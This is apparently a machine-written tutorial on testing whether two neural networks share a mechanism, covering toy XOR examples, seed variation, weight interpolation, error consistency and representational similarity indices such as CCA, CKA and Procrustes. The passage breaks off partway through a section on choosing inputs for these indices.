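# Testing Whether Two Neural Networks Share a Mechanism: Similarity Indices, Stitching and Interventions

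## What it means for two networks to share a mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. It does not directly constrain the steps in between, so two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. Two networks share a mechanism if they turn inputs into outputs by the same internal computation, at a stated level of detail. The level has to be stated because any two networks with the same outputs match if the description is coarse enough, while almost no two match weight by weight.

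Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have developed several families of methods to compare the internals of neural networks. These methods test different claims, and two networks can pass one test and fail another.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. A layer's activations on one input form a vector, and stacking these vectors for many inputs, one row per input, gives the layer's representation.

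Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every component reads from that vector and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while blocks of ordinary units (MLPs) transform the information at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the stream at any depth as the initial input vector plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what a single head contributed.

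Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in activation space that they think each represent one property of the input. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given task.

A training run is one pass through the whole training process, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network, usually with similar scores. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language-model training runs, found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds at each model size, with two outlier runs.

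### Why equal accuracy leaves the computation open

Test accuracy is an average over one set of examples, and many different functions can have the same average. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser from the same starting weights with six different seeds. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection. On a different collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest. The usual name for this is underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data of another kind.

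Two networks can work differently even if they agree on every possible input, so a broader test set will not always reveal the difference. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. A single picture therefore shows everything such a network does, and the same is true of each hidden unit (a unit between input and output). One network was evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and another learned to reproduce the same picture, a skull, by standard gradient training. Their hidden units differed even though their output pictures matched. The evolved network came close to handling each regularity of the image once and separately, whereas the trained one split regularities into redundant pieces and mixed them together. When the researchers varied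 individual weights, networks of the evolved kind were also far better at varying the underlying concepts in the image. The comparison shows that networks with the same behaviour can differ internally, but these are toy networks with unusual activation functions, so it says little about how often this happens in large models.

### Five claims of sameness

"These two networks do the same thing" can mean any of the following.

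- They give the same outputs on all relevant inputs, where somebody has to say which inputs are relevant.
- They hold the same information in a layer: whatever one can work out from the activations of one layer, one can work out from the other.
- They have the same features, so that directions standing for the same properties exist in both.
- They have the same causal structure. Parts of one network correspond to parts of the other, and replacing the activations of a part has the same effect on the output as the matching replacement in its counterpart.
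- They run the same algorithm, meaning the same steps at a stated level of description.

A very small task is enough to distinguish these. The XOR function takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two different networks, each with two hidden ReLU units, compute it. The sum network has hidden units ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second. The difference network has hidden units ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and its output is their sum. The table also shows a disguised copy of the sum network, which we will use later.

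| Input (a, b) | Sum network, hidden units | Difference network, hidden units | Disguised sum network, hidden units | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 20) | 0 |

The sum and difference networks agree on all four inputs, but their hidden layers hold different information. When only one bit is on, the sum network's layer does not show which one. The difference network's layer does, but it does not show whether two equal bits were both 0 or both 1. So the same outputs do not imply the same information, features, causal structure or algorithm. If fractional inputs count as relevant, the two networks do not even have the same outputs, because at a = b = 0.5 they output 1 and 0. Trained networks can also differ internally while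 solving the same task. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions in two families. The tables of similarities between inputs were nearly uncorrelated across the two families.

Two layers can hold the same information without having the same features. Suppose one layer stores the bits a and b, and another stores a and XOR(a, b). Both bits can be recovered from either layer, but no direction in the second layer represents b, because recovering b from it takes a nonlinear step. If two layers have the same features with the same values, however, they hold the same information, at least about the properties those features represent.

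A network can also contain features that don't affect its output. Both networks could have all four hidden units, with the first network's output using only the two sum units, the second's using only the two difference units, and the weights from the unused units set to zero. The hidden layers would then be identical on every input, and the outputs would still agree on all four pairs of bits. But setting ReLU(a + b) to zero on the input (1, 0) changes the first network's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. Two networks can therefore have identical features and identical outputs but different causal structures. Identical features don't guarantee identical outputs either, since a third network whose output uses only ReLU(a + b − 1) from the same layer computes AND.

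Causal claims are stronger, but they do not imply all the weaker ones. Suppose two networks each store a count from 0 to 3, one as a distance along a single direction and the other as the four corners of a square, in order. If each network's later layers can read its own code, replacing the count stored for one input with the count from another has the same effect in both networks. But in the second network, there is no direction along which the count increases steadily from 0 to 3. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where independently trained networks converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, from strong universality, where their representations also converge. They judge the strong version less well supported.

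A shared causal structure implies the same outputs, because a match under all replacements includes the case where each activation is replaced with its own value, which changes nothing. A shared algorithm implies a shared causal structure at the level of that algorithm, because of what researchers mean by "implements". In the definition that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) adopts, a map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, every state of the algorithm has some counterpart in the network, and interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as interventions on the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*, and it covers many methods, from activation swapping to sparse autoencoders. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the practical aim for large networks, such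 as language models, is an approximate match.

The last implication, from causal structure to algorithm, fails because a causal match covers only the parts someone has matched. For example, two networks might check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Both write the sorted list into a middle layer and then compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Replacing the sorted list with one from another input has the same effect in both networks. But one may sort by repeatedly picking the smallest remaining number, and the other by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. They run the same algorithm at the level of "sort, then compare" but use different algorithms to sort.

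Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used this same task. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They also argue that a definition of "same algorithm" fails unless it specifies a level of description. If the output is the only variable in the description, every network with that output qualifies, whereas if the description specifies every component and fixes how the components correspond, only the network itself qualifies.

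Finding that two networks fit the same algorithm is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it sounds, because a single network can fit several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. They then tested two candidate algorithms for causal alignment, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Two analysts could therefore report different algorithms for this one network and conclude that they had found different mechanisms. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Méloux and colleagues note that their alignment test is looser than full causal abstraction,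 which requires an account of all the network's states, so stricter criteria may reduce the number of explanations.

### Why raw weights do not compare

Two networks can share a mechanism even if their weights differ, so subtracting one set of weights from the other is not a reliable test. The disguised network in the table, for example, is the sum network with two changes that leave its output the same. First, the hidden units are swapped, along with their weights. The output is a sum over hidden units, so their order doesn't matter. Second, the weights and bias going into ReLU(a + b) are ten times larger, and the weight coming out is ten times smaller. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so the two factors cancel. On the input (1, 1), the original computes 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, and the copy computes −2 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 0.

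The two networks return the same output for every input, including fractional ones. But their weights are far apart when compared one by one, and averaging the weights produces a network that returns −5 on the input (1, 0), where both originals return 1.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d independent scaling factors for a layer of d ReLU units. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue the symmetries of other designs in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With tanh activation, one can flip the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. In a transformer, one can reorder the attention heads, and inside each head apply any invertible matrix to one set of weights and undo it in another. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, reordering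 and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks. ReLU networks can have additional hidden symmetries. For example, a unit that never switches on can have many different weights without affecting the network's output.

Comparing activations instead of weights removes only part of the problem. The hidden vectors for (1, 0) and (1, 1) are about 27 degrees apart in the sum network but under 3 degrees apart in the disguised copy, so a comparison based on angles would report a difference even though the two networks compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be changed so that its pattern of similarities between inputs correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference pattern, while it still computes exactly the same function. The layer must be wide enough, and the test inputs must have enough dimensions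 relative to their number. The theorem shows that such networks exist, not that training typically produces them. Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the version with the smallest weights can remove this ambiguity in the geometry.

Anyone comparing two networks must first decide which differences to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison measures, lists the usual candidates: reordering the units, rotating the whole space, scaling everything equally, shifting everything by a constant, and applying any invertible linear map, with or without a shift. Ignoring too little makes identical functions look different, as with the angles above, while ignoring too much hides real differences. Some researchers wanted to ignore every invertible linear map because the next layer could undo it. Others replied that all full-rank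 representations would then count as equivalent in a layer with more units than test inputs. Causal methods involve the same choice about the alignment map, the rule that specifies which activations correspond to which variable. Sun and Toneva warn that if every map is allowed, a match no longer provides information about the computation.

### What the comparison is for

Which claim to test depends on how the answer will be used. Explaining a large model's internals takes a lot of resources, so Sun and Toneva want to interpret a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. Because the explanation is about causes, the two models must share at least the same causal structure, and usually the same algorithm. Reusing a detector for some feature in a second model requires only that the feature exist there and that one can find it.

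Another purpose is to detect shortcuts. Suppose two classifiers recognise pneumonia equally well in X-rays from one hospital, but one relies on the lungs and the other on a mark that the hospital's machine leaves on the film. Ordinary test images will not distinguish them, but the one that relies on the mark will fail at another hospital. The aim here is to find a difference, and even a rough method may be enough to prompt a closer look. Klabunde and colleagues list other uses, including checking what an update changed, judging how well a small network has learned to imitate a large one, and choosing networks for an ensemble, in which several networks vote on the output.

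The main methods differ in the claim they bear on and in how much access they require.

| Method | Claim it bears on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing behaviour | Same outputs, on the inputs tried | Inputs and outputs only |
| Similarity index, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Same information in a layer, judged by how the layer arranges inputs | Activations of both networks on the same inputs; no training |
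| Stitching | Same information, in a form the other network's later layers can use | Weights of both networks, to run them joined; training of a small connecting map |
| Interchange interventions (swapping activations) | Same causal structure, for the parts tested | Ability to read and overwrite activations; an alignment map, often trained |
| Matching circuits | Same causal structure among named components | Activations, interventions and often weights; usually no training |
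| Fitting one algorithm to both networks | Same algorithm, at a stated level | A candidate algorithm, activations and interventions; often a trained alignment map |
| Matching individual units | Same features, if single units carry them | Activations on the same inputs; no training |
| Matching sparse autoencoder latents | Same features | Activations; training of one autoencoder per network |
| Crosscoder | Same features, and features found in only one network | Activations of both networks on the same inputs; training of one joint model |

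## Choosing inputs and controls, and comparing behaviour first

For every method in the table, a researcher starts by writing down which kind of sameness is claimed, at what level of description, on which inputs, and what result would count against the claim. "Both networks diagnose pneumonia from the lungs" is specific enough to be shown wrong, unlike "the networks are similar".

Each kind of network needs several seeds, because with only one network of each kind, a difference between the kinds can't be distinguished from a difference between training runs. The sixth layer of a twelve-layer network may do different work from the sixth layer of a network twice as deep, so one can compare many pairs of layers, but reporting only the best match inflates the score unless the controls get the same search. The relevant difference may also be in only part of the network. *Understanding the Inner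 Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared fine-tuned copies of one language model that had learned different strategies for the same task, and found that they differed mainly in their later layers.

### Inputs on which the cues conflict

A cue is a property of the input from which a network could work out the answer. In the X-ray example, the lungs and the hospital's mark are both cues. Both cues point to the same diagnosis in ordinary test images, so no number of those images can distinguish the two mechanisms. Distinguishing them requires images in which the cues point to different diagnoses.

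The best-known demonstration is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

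On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But a network can do well on MNLI without much grammar, for instance by checking whether the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The researchers also used HANS, a test set in which word overlap often points to the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies. The average was 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

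Two features of HANS are useful for building such a test. It includes pairs on which the overlap rule gives the right answer. Without them, a network that always answered "no" would appear to understand the grammar. It also includes several kinds of sentence on which the rule conflicts with the correct answer. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, so a test made only of passives would have missed the variation between copies.

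These are old results on a small model, but Ginjala and colleagues' six speech recognisers showed the same pattern in 2026, scoring nearly the same on familiar recordings and very differently on others. Small gaps between seeds need more caution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence-pair task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimate for unlimited test examples was 0.21, so most of the apparent variation came from chance in which examples the test set contained. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was real.

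With images, researchers can insert a cue themselves. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photographs from ten classes, in a position that depended on the class. They trained networks on images, 60% of which had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it, either in the standard way or with a method designed to remove reliance on the box. They tested the resulting networks on four versions of the images.

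| Test images | Accuracy after standard fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning designed to remove the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the place that matches the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two kinds of network look alike in the first row. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so the first kind was still following the box, while the second scored close to the 10% expected from guessing.

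Inputs like these are unnatural, and a network may treat them differently from ordinary ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and defended the practice by noting that neuroscientists learned a great deal about vision from artificial bars. Even so, a result on conflict inputs shows only which cue a network follows when the two disagree, and the network may use both when they agree.

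### Measuring agreement

Behaviour is worth comparing first because doing so takes little work and can settle the question early. Klabunde and colleagues note that if the outputs clearly differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. Similar outputs are much less conclusive, particularly if the inputs were easy.

Raw agreement is the share of inputs to which both networks give the same label. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' BERTs agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI pairs. But accurate networks often agree even if they compute different things. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on about 810 inputs and both wrong on about 10, so they will agree on correctness 82% of the time by chance alone.

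Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced for comparing networks with people, corrects for this. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the score is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two classifiers, observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and complete agreement gives 1. Agreement of 91% gives (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, which means they share 55 errors instead of the 10 expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) proves that when the accuracies are equal, kappa is the probability of copying in a simple model where the second classifier either copies the first or answers independently. A kappa of 0.5 is what we would see if it copied on half the inputs.

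The same formula gives a lower bound on the BERTs' kappa. Two networks that give the same label are both right or both wrong, so their agreement on correctness was at least 93.1%. Chance agreement at 84% accuracy is about 73%, so kappa was at least about 0.74. By this measure the BERTs behaved very similarly on MNLI, but some got every swapped sentence wrong while others got most right. Correcting for accuracy doesn't show which cue a network uses when the cues agree on the test inputs.

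Differences in accuracy limit kappa. If one network is 95% accurate and the other 75%, kappa cannot exceed 0.27, even if the worse network makes every error the better one makes. If one network makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is 0. Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 inputs the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2. They recommend at least 1,000 inputs, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. The interval can be estimated by randomly resampling the test inputs with replacement and recomputing kappa many times. When they did this for an earlier comparison of 52 vision models with people, they still found that people resemble one another more than models resemble people, but every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's.

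Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with CAPA, a measure that uses the full output probabilities. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, and the average over questions is the observed agreement. With k options per question, and m₁ and m₂ as the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, the expected agreement is m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(k − 1). CAPA then combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as kappa. At m₁ = m₂ = 0.9 with four options, the expected agreement is 81.3%, compared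 with 82% for error consistency, because two wrong answers match by chance only a third of the time.

CAPA does not measure whether two models' probabilities are equal, so even identical models can have a CAPA of 0. This happens if both give 50% to each of two options on every question, because their observed and expected agreement are then both 0.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is better suited to checking whether the outputs are the same. It measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average of the two and is zero only when they are equal, but it does not correct for accuracy.

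Even a high, well-measured score is limited evidence of a shared mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two of their vision networks may be an example. CORnet-S feeds activity back through its layers in imitation of the brain, and ResNet-50 passes activity only forward, yet their kappa was 0.71, compared with an average of 0.33 for pairs of people on the same images. High agreement may also be common to a whole generation of models, since Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

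### Controls

A score from any of the later methods is hard to interpret without scores from pairs of networks for which the researcher knows roughly what to expect.

| Control | How to build it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same recipe | Retrain each network, changing only the seed | Shows how far scores vary when nothing intended has changed |
| Untrained networks | Keep the architecture and use random initial weights | Shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the inputs |
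| Mismatched inputs | Pair one network's result on each input with the other's result on a different input | Shows what score arises when nothing links the two results |
| Known mechanisms | Build some pairs to share a mechanism and others to differ | Shows whether the method can tell them apart |

Runs with new seeds do not set a ceiling on similarity, because they may not share a mechanism, as the BERTs show. Agreement within a human reference group also varies. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models and ten human observers, kappa between pairs of observers ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

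For agreement on correctness, shuffling the inputs adds nothing new, because the average agreement over all shuffles equals the expected agreement in kappa's formula, which is 82% in the example. Similarity indices have no such simple formula for chance, so researchers shuffle the inputs to estimate it, as a later section explains.

The known-mechanism control is the most demanding. The disguised sum network from the previous section, paired with the original, is an easy positive case. Lubana and colleagues' box and no-box networks are a negative case, but a box in a fixed place is a very easy cue, so a method that tells these networks apart may still miss subtler differences. Sun and Toneva's hand-written sorting and counting algorithms provide both positive and negative cases.

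### Interpolating between the weights

One more test can come before the internal comparisons, because it needs the weights but no internal activations, except sometimes for alignment. It works only for networks with the same architecture. The researcher first reorders the second network's units to match the first's, either by making the weights as close as possible or by pairing units with similar activations. The researcher then blends the weights, taking (1 − λ) times the first network's and λ times the second's, and measures the loss (the error that training minimises) as λ goes from 0 to 1. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss along this path minus the average loss of the two original networks. If the barrier is near zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

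In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied this test to McCoy and colleagues' BERTs, without reordering. They found little or no barrier between copies that both did well on HANS or both did badly, but high barriers between copies that did well and copies that did badly. They measured these barriers on ordinary MNLI data, so the test detected a difference that ordinary accuracy had hidden. It is less clear that the barrier itself mattered, since plain distance between the weights sorted the copies similarly, and the two groups also differed in accuracy on MNLI.

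Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks have different mechanisms if no allowed rearrangement of the weights removes the barrier between them. They support this with a proof for a simplified case and with experiments in which a barrier separated networks that used the box from networks that did not, even after reordering. However, they define a network's mechanism as the set of input changes it is insensitive to, so two networks that use the same cue but process it differently would count as having the same mechanism.

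The condition about rearrangement is hard to meet. After reordering, the disguised sum network still has one unit scaled up by a factor of ten. Averaging its weights with the original's gives a network that returns about 3 on the input (1, 0), where both networks return 1. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily large, and that under some assumptions this is true even when reordering is allowed. Transformers have additional symmetries, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses to reduce barriers further.

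A missing barrier is weaker evidence than a barrier. It may only reflect a common origin, since networks that share their early training are often connected without any alignment (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026). It may also reflect the networks' size. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), making networks wider was enough for the blend to match the originals without reordering.

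Two networks can also have different mechanisms and no barrier between them. Suppose two cues, x and y, are equal in all the data, and the right answer is their common value. One network returns x and the other returns y. Every blend of the two returns (1 − λ)x + λy, which equals that common value, so the loss is zero along the whole path. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases but regard them as mainly theoretical, and suggest that connected networks could differ in mechanism only if their mechanisms were similarly complex. Their stricter version of the test also requires the loss to stay low on every altered version of the data, including versions where the cues conflict. These two networks fail it because they return 1 and 0 on the input x = 1, y = 0, and cannot both be right.

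## Computing a representational similarity index

Unlike weight blending, a similarity index can compare any layer of one network with any layer of another, even if their architectures differ. The researcher runs both networks on the same n inputs and records one layer's activations from each as matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. They then centre the matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that a constant offset in a unit's activation doesn't affect the index.

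This section uses a small example with four inputs that vary in two properties, x1 = (1, 1, −1, −1) and x2 = (1, −1, 1, −1). Network A's layer has two units, with activations x1 and x2. Network B's layer also has two units, with activations x1 and 3·x2. If we plot each input as a point with its two activations as coordinates, the four points form a square in A and a rectangle three times as tall as it is wide in B. Both layers carry the same information, since dividing B's second unit by 3 gives A's.

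### Indices that line up the units

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s. It forms a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units, with weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer runs out of directions. If the narrower layer has p units, the usual score is the average:

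mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

In the example, each layer contains x1 and x2 up to a scale factor, so both correlations are 1.

Some of the signals that CCA matches may be noise. To address this, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), first finds each layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It keeps enough components to cover a set share of the variance, usually 99%, and runs CCA on those. This can also remove real signals. If B held 20·x2, then x1 would make up only 0.25% of its variance and SVCCA would discard it. The score would still be 1, because A has a perfect match for the x2 that remains.

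*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos et al., 2018) introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the correlations but weights them. The weight αᵢ of correlation ρᵢ is the sum of the absolute dot products between the i-th weighted sum and each of X's units, so signals prominent in X count for more. The score is Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping the networks can change the score.

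Linear regression is also directional. It predicts each unit of X from all the units of Y, and the score, R², is the share of X's variance that the prediction explains. If network C has a single unit that holds x2, predicting C from A gives an R² of 1, but predicting A from C gives 0.5.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis allows less freedom than CCA or regression. It may rotate or reflect one cloud of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, but it may not stretch it. Write ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and YᵀX for the table of dot products between each unit of Y and each unit of X. Then

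Procrustes distance = smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·nuc(YᵀX))

where nuc, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). To ignore overall size as well, one divides each matrix by its own norm first. The normalized similarity is then

nuc(YᵀX) / (‖X‖·‖Y‖)

For A and B, the table of dot products has 4 and 12 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the similarity is 16 / (√8·√40), or about 0.89. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses an equivalent formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead divides the unnormalized distance by the norm of one of the matrices and subtracts the result from 1. For A and B, this would give 0.37 with B's norm and −0.41 with A's, so a Procrustes score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was normalized.

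Sorting many networks into groups requires a distance between them, and subtracting the similarity from 1 does not give a consistent one. With a column of zeros added to C to match the widths, this gives 0.11 from A to B, 0.05 from B to C and 0.29 from A to C, which is more than the 0.16 from A to C through B. Using the angle whose cosine is the similarity fixes this, because the angles are 27, 18 and 45 degrees, and the third is no larger than the sum of the first two. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that such angles always behave as distances. When they subtracted from 1 instead, about a tenth of 100,000 pairs of image networks had at least one inconsistency of this kind.

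### Indices that compare the inputs with one another

The other approach compares networks without matching their units. For each network, it builds a table of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. The index then compares the two tables.

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain regions whose cells have no known correspondence. RSA computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two networks' lists. The original version measures dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two activation patterns and compares the lists with Spearman's rank correlation. Because only ranks count, two layers match if they put the pairs of inputs in the same order from most to least similar. The correlation-based dissimilarity fails in our example because the correlation is undefined for an input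 that activates both units equally. With Euclidean distances instead, the RSA score for A and B is 0.87.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products between inputs instead, which are the entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. If each table is written out as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that the same number can be computed from the units:

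linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

For A and B this is 160 / (√32·√1312), or about 0.78. One can replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that emphasises nearby inputs and got similar results in most of their experiments. CKA and RSA are closely related. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that a version of RSA with squared distances and centred tables is equivalent to comparing the dot-product tables.

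Mutual nearest neighbours keeps only local structure. For each input, one finds the k inputs closest to it in each network and counts how many appear in both sets:

score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a study of whether different models converge on similar representations, adopted this index after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same kind of data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are. A and B score 1 at k = 2. At k = 1 the score depends on how ties are broken, because every point of A's square has two equally close neighbours. The definition in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore includes a fixed tie-breaking rule. The choice of k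 matters in general, because the score is always 1 when k includes all the other inputs. For unrelated layers the expected score is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

### What each index ignores

| Index | Ignores rotation and reflection? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the components kept span the same space |
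| PWCCA | Only in the layer that does not supply the weights | Yes | Only in the layer that does not supply the weights |
| Regression (predicting X from Y) | Yes | Yes | Only in Y |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranks) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normalized Procrustes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (Euclidean distances) | Yes | Yes | No |

Reordering the units is a special case of rotation and reflection, but rescaling a single unit is not. The original and disguised sum networks from the first section compute the same function. The mean CCA between their hidden layers is 1, but the linear CKA is about 0.98. Klabunde and colleagues list versions of CKA and Procrustes that are invariant only to the reordering and rescaling that ReLU permits.

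### Why the scores differ

The next table adds network D, whose units hold x1 and the product x1·x2, much like the layer in the first section that stored a and XOR(a, b).

| Index | A and B | A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalized Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranks) | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

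A and B contain the same two signals and differ only in the signals' strengths, which are (1, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B. CCA ignores the strengths. Normalized Procrustes is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of strengths, (1 + 3) / (√2·√10) = 0.89. CKA squares the strengths first, so it compares (1, 1) with (1, 9) and gets 10 / (√2·√82) = 0.78. These simplified calculations work because each signal in A exactly matches one in B. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) makes the comparison in general form and finds that CCA assigns zero distance however much the strengths differ, while CKA depends on the fourth powers of the strengths.

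Whether strength should count depends on the claim. A linear readout with freely chosen weights recovers x1 equally well from A and B. But Kornblith and colleagues argue that strength matters in trained networks, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, and networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar large components.

A and D also carry the same information, but recovering x2 from D takes a nonlinear step, as with the XOR layer. Every index gives D a much lower score. These indices therefore test whether two representations hold the same information in a linearly related form or a similar arrangement, and a low score does not show that information is missing.

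### Choosing inputs, rows and widths

CCA needs many more inputs than units. It is unchanged by any invertible linear map, and Kornblith and colleagues prove that it therefore cannot tell full-rank layers apart once they have at least as many units as inputs. With centred columns, the problem starts one unit earlier. For example, linear combinations of three units in a full-rank layer can produce every possible centred signal on four inputs, so two unrelated layers of this kind have canonical correlations of 1.

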